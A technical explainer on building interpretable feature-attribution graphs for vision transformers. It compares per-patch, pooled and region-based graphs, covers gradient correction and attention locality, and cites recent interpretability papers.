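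The result is harder to read because a score may be the sum of hundreds of small terms. Grouping the terms can help. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start from a property that a query and a key may share, such as a category. They average the product of query and key vectors over pairs that match in this property, and subtract the average over pairs that don't. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent pairs of directions, then finds the few directions through which the property affects the score. In small attention heads with known features, the method found the right number of directions unless the head had too few dimensions for all the features. In that case, the head mixed the features and the method could not separate them. Lee and colleagues also applied the method to two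 language models. An image version could compare patch pairs on the same object with pairs on different objects.

Another remedy is to change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every query-key pair a gate that is either open or closed. They then trained existing language models to keep as few gates open as possible while holding the prediction loss close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its gates open, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, a larger language model, kept 0.44% open.

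Across ten pruned graphs for GPT-2, 90% of an edge's score came from 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. Splitting the edges of one graph took minutes instead of hours, because a closed gate contributes exactly zero. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the edge from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

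Draye and colleagues did not show this for vision, and their GPT-2 processed sequences of only 64 tokens. If ViT-B/16 could reach the same 0.22%, a head would keep about 85 of its 38,809 attention weights per image. But a model that gathers weak evidence from many patches might lose accuracy long before it became that sparse. The graph would also describe the retrained model, which may not compute its answer the way the original did. Patches would still compete for attention, because the gates act after the softmax and a patch behind a closed gate still takes weight away from the others.

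### What attracts attention in an image

Most studies of query-key scores in vision transformers don't use sparse features. An early study, *AttentionViz* (2023), plotted queries and keys together and found heads that match patches by colour or brightness. Another head separates patches by the frequency and angle of their patterns. In pictures of concentric circles, this head makes patches attend to others with similar curvature.

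Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, applied singular value decomposition to the matrix that combines a head's query and key weights:

$$x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_p = \sum_n (x_q^\top u_n)\,\sigma_n\,(v_n^\top x_p)$$

Each term, or mode, pairs a direction $u_n$ at the reading patch with a direction $v_n$ at the patch it reads from. A ViT-B/16 head has at most 64 modes, far fewer than 1,024 feature pairs, and finding them requires no autoencoder. Some modes link parts of an object, others an object and its background. In most of the 16 models, the two directions of a mode are similar in early layers, so patches attend to patches like themselves. In later layers the directions differ more, and attention to the background and to other objects increases. In the last layers of some self-supervised models (which learn without labels), patches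 again attend to similar patches.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* combined such modes with its split into content and position. In a supervised ViT-B/16 and in DINOv2, a self-supervised model, content-content terms made up the largest part of the scores, followed by content-position terms. DINOv2 had more of the latter in every layer. Many heads specialise in one kind of term, which suggests that a short annotation per head is often enough. But these figures measure the terms before the softmax, where even a large term has no effect on attention if it is equal for all patches.

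*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) shows that in layers 11 to 13 of CLIP ViT-L/14, a few tokens receive a large proportion of the attention from all tokens. These attention sinks affect every edge in their layer. If a sink's score drops enough to take its weight from 0.6 to nearly 0, all the other weights grow by a factor of about 2.5, because the weights sum to 1. A graph that lists only the patches with useful content will miss this effect.

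A builder can use the weights alone to look for features to watch. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes the score of every feature as a query against every other feature as a key, then applies a softmax over the whole dictionary. "Key hubs" are features that receive a lot of attention from their strongest queries in at least one head. The softmax includes thousands of features that are absent from any particular image, so a hub is only a candidate until the builder has checked scores on real images.

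### Whether patches of one object recognise each other

If an image contains two trucks, each wheel should contribute to the representation of its own truck. The wheel feature is the same on both trucks, so the attention weights have to determine which truck each wheel contributes to.

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier on the model's activations, to predict whether two patches lie on the same object. On DINOv2-Large, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". This shows that the residual stream contains the information, but attention weights correlated only weakly with the probe's score. In two examples from middle layers, the correlations were 0.163 and 0.201, so the score accounted for 3–4% of the variation in attention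 weights.

The probe can also use proximity and object class, which are easier cues than object identity. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) found that for large objects in DINOv3, the probability of recognising that two patches belong together falls from 0.74 for patches less than three apart to 0.50 at distances above 22. At the same distance, the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes.

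*Objects as Addresses* (2026) removes both cues by comparing patch pairs on one object with pairs on two objects of the same category, at the same distance and in the same direction. It measures this separation with AUC, the probability that a same-object pair scores higher than a different-object pair, where 0.5 is chance. In all eight models, queries, keys and attention weights separated objects better than the residual stream or the values (the vectors that a head copies). The table compares some of these results with the probe's.

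| Model | Probe's gain over always answering "different" (Li and colleagues) | AUC of values (*Objects as Addresses*) | AUC of attention weights (*Objects as Addresses*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 14.9 points | 0.636 | 0.795 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 11.6 points | 0.598 | 0.648 |
| CLIP | 10.3 points | 0.648 | 0.779 |
| MAE | 3.7 points | 0.700 | 0.812 |

The probe results for the last three rows come from larger versions of the models. Even so, the contrast is large for MAE, which is trained to fill in missing patches and comes last with the probe but first with attention weights. The supervised model does well with the probe, probably because recognising classes helps there, but none of its heads stands out at separating objects of the same class. An annotation that explains attention by "same object" may therefore work for one model but not for another of the same size.

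*Objects as Addresses* also explains how a layer 10 head in DINOv2 separates objects. Patches of one person tend to read from a common region, even if they look different. A quadratic function of row and column captures 91% of the variation in the average key across positions. A query's dot products with the function's coefficients give five numbers that define a preferred region. In 215 photographs with several people, the centre of this region explained 62% of the variation in where patches read from.

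To test whether these numbers control attention, the researchers took a patch on one person and gave its query the five numbers from a patch on another person. Attention moved towards the other person, and the predicted shifts explained 82% of the variation in the actual shifts. Random changes of equal size had little effect. Later heads still favoured the original person, so the edit changed where this head attended but not which person the model as a whole assigned the patch to.

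For this head, a list of content features would leave out much of the reason for an edge, so the annotation should also include the position terms and show the preferred region on the image.

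## Keeping patches separate or pooling them

Suppose a wheel feature is active at 12 patches of a truck photograph. A per-patch graph has 12 nodes for the feature, and a pooled graph has one. The per-patch graph can show that the rear wheel affected the classification while the front wheel did not, but it may have thousands of nodes. The pooled graph fits on a page, but it combines the two wheels into one node.

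*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim et al., NeurIPS 2025) presents the most complete pooled method for vision transformers.

### How the residual replacement model builds a graph

Kim and colleagues build graphs whose nodes are token-averaged features and error terms, with edges only between adjacent layers. The output m is the logit of the target class minus the average logit of all classes, so a feature that raises every class's logit equally has no effect on m.

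Averaging hides how a feature is spread over the image. A wheel feature with activation 8 at 12 of the 197 tokens averages 0.49, the same as a texture feature with activation 0.49 at every token.

The method selects features from the output backwards:

1. In the last layer, keep the k features with the largest effect on m.
2. In the layer before, add up each feature's edges to the features already kept, and keep the k features with the largest sums.
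3. Repeat this down to the first layer.

Earlier methods ranked a feature by its effect through all later features, whether or not those features were in the circuit. Suppose feature A has a total effect of 1.0, of which only 0.1 passes through features in the circuit, and feature B has a total effect of 0.4, all of it through the circuit. The earlier methods would rank A above B, but edge-based selection reverses the order because B has the larger effect through the circuit.

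The graph for a picture of a Granny Smith apple is easy to follow because it has only three features per layer. Features for green dominate up to layer 5. A feature for round shapes appears in layer 6, and one for round fruit appears in layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that fires only on Granny Smith apples combines colour and shape, and it persists through the last layer.

### From patch pairs to one backward pass

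Write $u_i$ for the upstream feature at token i and $d_j$ for the downstream feature at token j. The pooled edge is the sum of the edge scores over all pairs of tokens:

$$I(u \to d) = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \frac{\partial m}{\partial d_j}\,\frac{\partial d_j}{\partial u_i}\,(u_i - u_i')$$

For ViT-B/16, T is 197 and the sum has 38,809 terms. The middle factor, the response of d at one token to u at another, takes the most computation. A backward pass computes the derivative of a single number with respect to everything upstream. Computing the terms separately therefore takes one pass for each downstream feature at each token, or T × f passes for a layer with f features.

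The last factor does not depend on j, so it can move out of the inner sum:

$$I(u \to d) = \sum_{i}\Big[\sum_{j} \frac{\partial m}{\partial d_j}\,\frac{\partial d_j}{\partial u_i}\Big](u_i - u_i')$$

An earlier backward pass from the output has already supplied the values of $\partial m/\partial d_j$. Call them $c_j$ and treat them as constants. A weighted sum of derivatives is the derivative of the weighted sum, so

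$$I(u \to d) = \sum_{i} \frac{\partial}{\partial u_i}\Big(\sum_{j} c_j\, d_j\Big)\,(u_i - u_i')$$

The expression in round brackets is a single number for each downstream feature. One backward pass gives its derivative with respect to every upstream feature at every token. The number of passes per layer falls from T × f to f, which is why the method is about 200 times faster. The shortcut adds no approximation of its own, because it only reorders the sum. The code must detach the $c_j$ from the computation, or the pass will also differentiate the gradients. The paper calls the shortcut the Jacobian-vector product trick, although software libraries usually call the operation a vector-Jacobian product.

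A small example shows what the pass keeps. Let the upstream feature be active at patches 1 and 2, with $u_i - u_i'$ equal to 2 and 1, and let the downstream feature be active at patches A and B, with $c_j$ equal to 0.6 and 0.1. If $d_A$ responds to the two upstream patches with 0.2 and 0.3, and $d_B$ with 0.5 and −0.4, the scores are:

| | To patch A | To patch B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From patch 1 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
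| From patch 2 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.48 |

The backward pass starts from $0.6\,d_A + 0.1\,d_B$ and gives derivatives of 0.17 at patch 1 and 0.14 at patch 2. Multiplying these by 2 and 1, respectively, gives the row totals, 0.34 and 0.14. Only the last step pools the patches, by adding these totals to get the pooled edge of 0.48.

The row totals show how much each source token contributes to this edge. The builder can get them without extra computation by saving the values before the final addition, which requires storing one number per token.

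The pass loses only the destination, because it merges patches A and B before it starts. Forward-mode differentiation can recover the column totals with one pass per upstream feature. Each pass shifts the feature at all tokens together, in proportion to $u_i - u_i'$, and records the response of every $d_j$. The two sets of totals together still don't determine the four scores inside the table. To find out which source patch influenced which destination patch, the builder has to run a separate backward pass for each destination.

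### Correcting the gradients

The edge scores are only as good as the gradients, and in vision transformers ordinary gradients are a poor guide to what contributed to an output. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, trace this to a property they call FullGrad-completeness. A function has it if multiplying each input and each bias by its gradient, then adding everything up, gives exactly the output:

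$$f(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,x + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}\,b_i$$

Convolutional networks with ReLU have this property, but transformers don't, because they multiply and divide quantities that both depend on the input. For example, if f(x) = x · x and x = 3, the output is 9 but the gradient is 6, so gradient times input gives 18, twice the output. Layer normalization causes the opposite error. Making a token's vector 10% longer barely changes the normalized vector, so the gradient along the vector is close to zero. Gradient times input then assigns almost nothing to the input, even though the output depends on it entirely.

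LibraGrad changes only the backward pass, where it freezes the attention pattern and the divisor in layer normalization, as graph builders do for per-patch edges. GELU, the activation function in ViT-B/16's MLP blocks, multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1, and LibraGrad freezes this gate too.

With x · x, holding one factor constant gives a gradient of 3 and a contribution of 9, as it should be.

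When attention is frozen, a pooled graph also leaves out any effect a feature has on where heads attend. Holding the gate constant makes the MLP blocks linear for the current image, so contributions through them add up, but this doesn't predict how removing a feature would change the gate.

Mehri and colleagues tested the correction by hiding the parts of an image that an attribution method ranks highest and measuring how quickly the model's accuracy drops. On ImageNet with ViT-B, the correction raised the score of FullGrad+, which adds up gradient contributions from all layers, from 44.2 to 63.1. A random ranking scored 26.5. The correction raised the score of plain gradient times input much less, from 34.4 to 38.6, and lowered it from 25.5 to 21.6 on a set of medical X-rays.

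Kim and colleagues extended LibraGrad to the features inside the network. Their autoencoders divide each token's vector by its standard deviation before encoding and multiply by it afterwards, so the researchers also hold the standard deviation constant. They leave out the bias terms of the completeness equation, so the feature and error scores alone may not add up to the logit.

### What the reported scores compare

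Kim and colleagues tested their circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. The table gives faithfulness in percent, averaged over circuit sizes from no features to all of them. The scores therefore don't apply to the small graphs with three features per layer.

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Naive: features ranked by total effect, ordinary gradients | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
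| Features ranked by edges into the circuit, ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Features ranked by edges into the circuit, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Neurons instead of features, otherwise the same method | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

For the supervised ViT, edge-based selection adds 9.3 points to the naive circuit, and gradient correction adds another 19.9. For CLIP, edge-based selection adds only 1.5 points and gradient correction adds 30.1, nearly all of the improvement. The selection rule matters little: keeping a fixed number of features per layer, a fixed percentage, or enough to reach a threshold gives between 93.6% and 95.0% for the supervised ViT.

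Every row of the table pools over tokens. Kim and colleagues did not build a per-patch circuit for comparison, so the 94.1% is evidence for their selection method and gradients but does not show how much is lost by pooling. The test could hardly detect that loss anyway, because a circuit keeps or removes a feature as a whole. A circuit that needs the wheel feature at a single patch keeps it at all 197 tokens.

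### Effects that cancel

Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle in front of a truck. At the truck's wheel, the wheel feature raises the truck feature, and the edge score is +0.9. At the bicycle's wheel, the wheel feature raises features that compete with the truck feature, and the score is −0.9. Adding the scores gives a pooled edge of zero, the same as for a feature with no effect, while adding their absolute values gives 1.8.

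The error spreads when the builder selects features by working backwards from later layers to earlier ones. A wheel feature with a score of zero doesn't enter the circuit, so the search never reaches the features in earlier layers that activated it. Mazur and colleagues avoid this in their image generator by pooling only after the search. They write that cancellation did not appear to be a limiting factor for the features they analysed, but they report no measurement of it.

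A source map reveals some of the cancellation at no extra cost. Write $I_{ij}$ for the score from token i to token j. Then

$$\Big|\sum_{i,j} I_{ij}\Big| \;\le\; \sum_i \Big|\sum_j I_{ij}\Big| \;\le\; \sum_{i,j} |I_{ij}|$$

The left side is the size of the pooled edge, and the middle is the sum of absolute values in the source map. With the two wheels, the left side is 0 and the middle is 1.8, so the source map shows the cancellation. But if a single wheel patch sends +0.9 to one destination and −0.9 to another, its value in the source map is also zero. Ranking features by the middle quantity is safer than ranking by the pooled edge, but it can still miss features whose effects cancel across destinations.

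In language models, letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions can change which edges look important. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The nodes in their graphs are model components such as attention heads, not features. They ranked the edges once by adding up the absolute scores at all positions, and once by letting positive and negative scores cancel within each sentence first. The two rankings differed in 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Using the same ranking method on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%.

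Haklay and colleagues also found that summing scores across positions favours edges with a weak effect at many positions over edges with a strong effect at one. When they ranked edges by their largest score at any position instead of by the sum of absolute scores, 17.5% of the top 1% of edges changed, compared with 3.6% between subsets of the data. In an image, a road-texture feature that contributes 0.02 at each of 100 patches would total 2.0 and outrank a manufacturer's badge that contributes 1.5 at one patch. The road does contribute more in total, but a per-patch circuit needs a hundred edges to include it and only one to include the badge.

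Their own method scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the edges through which a head reads from other positions, by replacing one query, key or value vector at a time. In GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, the resulting circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignore position. On a task where the model completes a range of years, the position-specific circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness.

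Nobody has published this comparison for feature circuits in vision transformers, and the percentages may not hold for them. Neighbouring patches often show the same surface and may have similar effects, whereas each word in a short sentence has its own role. But an image also has many more positions where effects can cancel.

### Which colour belongs to which shape

Pooling also removes information about which properties belong to the same object. Suppose one image shows a red square beside a blue circle, and another shows a red circle beside a blue square. Each object covers 20 patches. The model has separate features for red, blue, square and circle, each with activation 5 wherever its property is present. Averaged over 197 tokens, all four features have activation 0.51 in both images, so the two pooled graphs have the same nodes with the same values. In a per-patch graph, red and square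 share 20 patches in the first image and none in the second.

Adding features for left and right doesn't help, since both images have something on each side. The pooled graphs have different nodes only once the model has a feature for the combination, such as one for red squares. The Granny Smith feature in layer 9 is a feature of this kind. Pooling therefore loses the most information in layers where the model has not yet combined the properties. It also loses the most for objects that the model distinguishes only by location, such as the people separated by the DINOv2 head, because a pooled node has no location.

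Storing an activation map with each pooled node partly remedies this. In the example, the map for red overlaps the map for square in one image and the map for circle in the other. Mazur and colleagues show a similar case with image generator prompts. For "A red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the pooled graph of a feature for red contains three location features for "left" and none for "right". When the researchers swapped the objects, the graph contained the three features for "right" instead. The stored maps show that these features fire on the words for the red object and its location. These maps cover prompt words, but the same reasoning applies to maps of image patches. Overlapping maps show that two properties occur in the same place, but they don't show that the model used them together.

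### The case for pooling

Kim and colleagues give two main reasons for pooling besides speed. The first is that many tokens encode similar features, so the interactions between individual tokens add little information. The second is that the pooled graph resembles the graphs of convolutional networks, which people find easier to read.

Figures from Ding and colleagues support the claim that features repeat across patches. Their transcoders for a CLIP model with 49 patches allow 1,024 active features per token, out of 49,152 in each layer. Only about 5% of the features, or 2,460 per layer, are active anywhere in a typical image, although the patches together have about 50,000 slots, enough to activate every feature once. An active feature therefore appears in up to 20 of the 49 patches on average. Sparser dictionaries may show less repetition.

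Repetition is a good reason to merge neighbouring patches on the same surface, but a weaker reason to merge wheels in opposite corners of the image, which may belong to different vehicles.

The comparison with convolutional networks is only partly right, because edges in a convolutional network's graph include the spatial offset between two features, whereas a pooled edge in a vision transformer is a single number that doesn't include the offset.

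Pooling may also simplify a graph less than the node counts suggest. It reduced Mazur and colleagues' graphs for image features from roughly 10,000 nodes to a median of 900, and pruning left 310. But their search keeps at most 1,000 feature nodes, so about 90% of the nodes before pooling were error terms and model inputs, which have a separate node at each position. After pooling, at most 66 of the 900 nodes can be errors or inputs, so at least 830 are features. Most of the reduction therefore came from merging nodes that a reader would not interpret anyway. Someone building a graph could pool only the errors and inputs and keep the features separate by patch, at least when the search has already selected the most influential ones.

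### Abstract concepts in icons

Some questions don't require patch positions. Ding and colleagues asked whether vision transformers recognise abstract concepts through concrete things that stand for them, such as anger through fire. They call the resulting graphs metonymic circuits, after metonymy, in which a related thing stands for what is meant. Their dataset covers 1,355 abstract concepts with 269,610 icons, which have little background and few objects. In their pooled graphs, credit passes back from the concept's logit. Each feature receives a share of the credit of the later features it contributes to, in proportion to its edges.

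The circuits for CLIP have 162 feature nodes per image on average. Perceptual features, such as colours and shapes, dominate all layers, while the share of object, abstract and text features grows with depth. For icons with written words, the circuits show a different route, from perceptual features to text features. This route is much weaker in DINOv2, which learns without captions. Human judges examined links between concrete features and concepts. They found a specific relation, such as cause and effect, in 74.6% of the links for which a majority agreed, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired features with the wrong concepts.

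Experiments support the choice of features. Adding strong noise to the features that carry half of the credit reduced the probability of the correct concept about sevenfold, while adding it to the same number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect. However, the circuit is not sufficient alone. When Ding and colleagues disabled all features outside the circuit, the logit was about as low as with every feature disabled. Restoring the 4% of outside features with the highest activations brought back 98% of the logit, but only if the circuit was intact. When a random circuit of the same size replaced it, restoring the same outside features brought back less than 25%.

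These experiments test whether fire matters for "angry", but they don't test the edges. The appendix defines an edge as the upstream activation times the decoder–encoder match, which is the formula for information that stays at its patch. When activations are averaged over patches, this formula can produce an edge between features that are never active at the same patch. Suppose a sky feature has activation 5 at 14 of the 49 patches and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 1.43, and its match with a wheel feature is 0.4. The edge is 0.57 even if the wheel feature is active only at other patches and no attention head moved information between them.

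Pooling patches is less of a problem for an icon with one object on a plain background than for a street scene, because most of the icon's active features belong to that object.

### Between one node and 197

A builder can keep some of the positions without keeping all of them.

**Object regions.** A node can stand for one feature in one region of the image, such as the truck, the bicycle or the road. The edge from feature u in region R to feature d in region S is the sum over the patch pairs that connect them:

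$$I(u,R \to d,S) = \sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in S} I_{ij}$$

The shortcut still works with regions. The builder runs one backward pass for each downstream feature in each destination region, then adds up the source map's values within each source region. With five regions and the class token, this takes 6 passes per downstream feature instead of 197. The two wheels, with scores of +0.9 and −0.9, now have separate edges, and the red square can be distinguished from the red circle, though effects within a region can still cancel.

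People can outline the regions by hand. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) instead groups patches automatically, using the attention between them, their distance and the requirement that each region be connected. It uses the regions to train autoencoders for vision-language models, penalizing features that spread over many regions, but a circuit graph could use the same grouping for its nodes. However, grouping patches by attention could hide exactly the edges along which attention moves information within a region. Using the same regions in all layers is simplest, because a feature's position then stays comparable across layers.

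Haklay and colleagues tested a similar compromise for text. They divided each sentence into spans by role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model proposed the spans. When it was given a measure of how much each word mattered to the model under study, the circuits were about as faithful as with spans designed by people. Without that measure, it put all four digits of a year into one span, while the human design separated the first two digits from the last two, which made small circuits more faithful. An outline around a whole truck could similarly be too coarse if the vision transformer processes wheels and cab differently. The spans must also appear in the same order in every sentence, and objects in photographs won't. To average over images, a builder would have to match regions by role, such as "animal" or "background", wherever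 they appear.

**Patches and class token.** Another option is to give each feature two nodes, one pooled over the patches and one for the class token. If a feature has activation 6 at the class token and zero elsewhere, its average over all 197 tokens is only 0.03, even though the classifier uses the class token directly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some interactions between tokens can be important, and give the example of the class token's interaction with the other tokens, which they leave to future work.

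Large models give another reason to separate the two. *Register and [CLS]tokens induce a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) reports that the representation of the whole image corresponds to that of its patches in small DINOv2 models, but no longer does in large ones. Registers are extra tokens that, like the class token, are not tied to any patch of the image. Averaging them with the patches can therefore mix unrelated information, so they also need their own node.

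A graph can keep one pooled node per feature and save a source map for each edge. Saving the maps adds no nodes or backward passes. A reader can click on the edge from the wheel feature to the truck feature and see which wheel contributed, but not which truck received the contribution.

| Representation | Nodes per feature and layer | Backward passes per downstream feature | Positions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
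| Per-patch nodes | Up to 197 | Up to 197 | None |
| Five regions and the class token | Up to 6 | Up to 6 | Patches within a region |
| Patches and class token | Up to 2 | Up to 2 | All patches, unless the builder saves source maps |
| Pooled node with source map | 1 | 1 | Destination |
| Pooled node | 1 | 1 | Source and destination |

### Choosing by the question

The right representation depends on what the reader wants to find out:

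- **Which features led to the class?** Use pooled nodes, and rank them by the absolute values in their source maps so that opposite effects don't hide a feature.
- **Which part of the image did the influence come from?** Use pooled nodes with source maps.
- **When does the class token acquire a feature?** Give the class token its own nodes.
- **Which of several objects has a property, or supplied the evidence?** Use regions, provided that they separate the objects.
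- **Which patch influenced which other patch, and through which head?** Use per-patch nodes.

If the question isn't known in advance, a graph builder can start with pooled nodes and source maps, then split any node whose map has large values of both signs or bright spots on different objects. Splitting ten downstream features takes at most 1,970 backward passes, compared with 6,304 per layer for a full per-patch graph with 32 active features per token.

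## Limiting early-layer edges to nearby patches

Leaving out edges between distant patches also shrinks a per-patch graph. A convolutional layer has no such edges because each unit takes input only from a local window. If the early layers of a vision transformer also mix only neighbouring patches, whoever builds the graph can drop these edges from those layers before scoring the rest.

A 14 × 14 grid has 196 × 196 = 38,416 ordered pairs of patches, including each patch paired with itself. If a patch may read only from the 3 × 3 block around it, the 144 inner patches have 9 sources each, the 48 along the sides have 6, and the 4 in the corners have 4. This leaves 1,600 pairs, about 1/24 of the original number.

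| Window around each patch | Pairs kept | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1,600 | 24 times |
| 5 × 5 | 4,096 | 9.4 times |
| 7 × 7 | 7,396 | 5.2 times |
| 11 × 11 | 15,376 | 2.5 times |

The class token has no position, so a distance limit can't be applied to its 393 pairs. Keeping them all brings the total for a 3 × 3 neighborhood to 1,993 pairs. With 32 active features per token, that leaves about 2 million candidate edges between adjacent layers instead of 40 million.

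One backward pass from a downstream node gives the edges from all upstream nodes, near or far, so limiting edges to nearby patches doesn't by itself reduce the number of passes. But destinations whose windows don't overlap can share a pass. With 3 × 3 windows, patches at least three rows or three columns apart have no source in common, so nine passes cover a downstream feature at all 196 patches. The code has to set attention weights outside the windows to zero during these passes. It also has to compute the edges from the class token separately, since every patch can attend to that token.

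### Mean attention distance

The usual measure of whether a head is local is its mean attention distance. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, first remove the class token and rescale each patch's remaining weights so that they sum to one. Measured in patch widths, the distance is then

$$D_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\sum_{p}\tilde A^h_{q\leftarrow p}\,\lVert r_p - r_q\rVert$$

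where N is the number of patches, $\tilde A$ stands for the rescaled weights and $r_p$ is the row and column of patch p. The result is an average over all reading patches, and usually over many images.

Suppose a patch gives 0.4 of its attention to itself, 0.3 to its right-hand neighbour, 0.1 to a patch ten columns away and 0.2 to the class token. Without the class token, the weights are rescaled to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The patch's mean distance is 0.375 × 1 + 0.125 × 10 = 1.625 patch widths, or 26 pixels in ViT-B/16. A head that attended equally to all 196 patches would have a mean distance of about 7.3 patch widths.

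Papers report distances in different units. Some use pixels, while Santiago Toledo and Martínez divide by the diagonal of the grid, which is 18.4 patch widths for a 14 × 14 grid. On that scale, the distance of 1.625 patch widths becomes 0.09.

A head with a low mean distance can still have long edges. A second head could give 0.375 of its attention to a patch at distance 1 and 0.625 to a patch at distance 2, and its mean would also be 1.625. A 5 × 5 window would keep all of the second head's attention but cut an eighth of the first head's. To prune edges, a builder therefore needs to know the share of attention outside each possible window as well as the mean.

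### How local early layers are

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured attention distances on 5,000 images. In models trained on 300 million images, the two lowest layers contained both local and global heads, while all heads in the two highest layers were global. Two large models trained only on ImageNet, with its 1.2 million images, did not learn to attend locally in their lower layers and classified images much less accurately.

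The early global heads also compute something different from the local ones. Raghu and colleagues compared the outputs of groups of first-layer heads with the lower layers of a convolutional network. The most local heads were the most similar, and the similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew. A graph that keeps only short edges would therefore make the model look more like a convolutional network than it is.

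Training techniques, like the amount of data, influence how local a model's heads become. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained a small vision transformer on the 50,000 small training images of CIFAR-100, using eight combinations of three techniques. One of these, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. The most local head had a distance of at most 0.024 of the diagonal in all four combinations with CutMix, and at least 0.210 in the four without it. They trained only one model per combination, so the exact values may vary between runs.

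The lowest value, 0.008, corresponds to 0.08 patch widths on the 8 × 8 grid. Any other patch is at least one patch width away, so this head gives at least 92% of its patch attention to the reading patch itself. Because it moves hardly anything between patches, a graph can leave out nearly all its edges.

In newer models, the most local layers aren't always the first ones, though the first layers of CLIP ViT-L/14 do seem to be local. In *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect AI-generated images from the features of single layers. The earliest layers did less well than the middle ones, and they write that this is probably because the early features are highly localised. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) measured attention distances directly in 24-layer models that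 they trained on ImageNet with the DINOv3 and MAE methods. They trained some models at full depth from the start and "grew" others from four layers by repeatedly inserting copies of existing layers.

| Model | Where attention is most local |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 method, full depth from the start (Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues) | Around layer 11 |
| DINOv3 method, grown (Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues) | Layers 3–6 |
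| MAE method, grown (Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues) | Third layer of each group of four |

In the grown MAE model, attention is global in the first layer of each group of four, including the first layer of the network. A rule such as "use 3 × 3 windows in layers 1 to 4" would therefore remove the long-range edges in layer 1. These layer numbers may not hold for Meta's released DINOv3 models either, because they were trained on a different and much larger dataset. The builder has to measure attention in the model that the graph describes.

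### Corners, curves and positions

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim and colleagues found that the earliest features of a supervised ViT-B/16 mostly detect patterns inside a single patch. When a corner spans several patches, attention evidently doesn't bring the missing part to their layer 0 corner detector, so a graph of this feature may need no edges from other patches.

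Curve detectors appear by layer 2. To test them, Kim and colleagues made synthetic images with a curve in every patch, varied its angle and curvature, and recorded each feature's highest activation at each angle. Each detector responded most strongly to one angle, and together they covered the full circle. But because every patch contained its own curve, a feature could respond this way without using information from neighbouring patches. Showing that a detector combines patches would require drawing a curve across several patches and blanking out the neighbours one at a time.

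Kim and colleagues also traced a circuit for a layer 3 feature that detects the upper half of a curve. They used their pooled method to explain the feature's activation instead of a class logit. Colour contrasts in layer 0 feed a line detector in layer 1, which feeds a curve detector in layer 2. Lines and curves together activate the layer 3 feature. Researchers had found the same steps from contrast to line to curve in InceptionV1, a convolutional network.

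The pooled circuit doesn't show which neighbour supplied which line. An arch has a rising line on the left and a falling line on the right, while a valley has the falling line on the left and the rising line on the right. A pooled graph has the same line nodes with the same activations for both shapes. Per-patch edges would show which side each line is on.

Edges between nearby patches would be enough to build such a curve. Three attention blocks lie between the features of layer 0 and those of layer 3. If each block moves information by at most one patch, the layer 3 feature can draw on a 7 × 7 square of patches, or 112 × 112 pixels. The circuit doesn't show whether the model uses only information from within that square.

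A third group of early features responds to where a patch is. Kim and colleagues found these position detectors by computing the mutual information between a feature's firing and the patch position:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\ln\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\ln\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

Here T is the number of patches, $f_p$ is how often the feature fires at patch p, and f is how often it fires overall. A feature that fires equally often at every patch scores 0. A feature that fires in half of all images at each patch in one row, and in 1% of images at every other patch, scores 0.082. The researchers counted features scoring above 0.05 as position detectors. These features respond to particular rows, columns or single patches in the early layers, and their maps are more diffuse in deeper layers.

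A feature can also score high because it responds to content that tends to appear in one place, such as sky at the top of an image. Shuffling the contents of the patches while leaving the position signal in place can distinguish such a feature from a true position detector, which will still activate at the same positions. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi et al., 2026) uses this kind of shuffling as a control.

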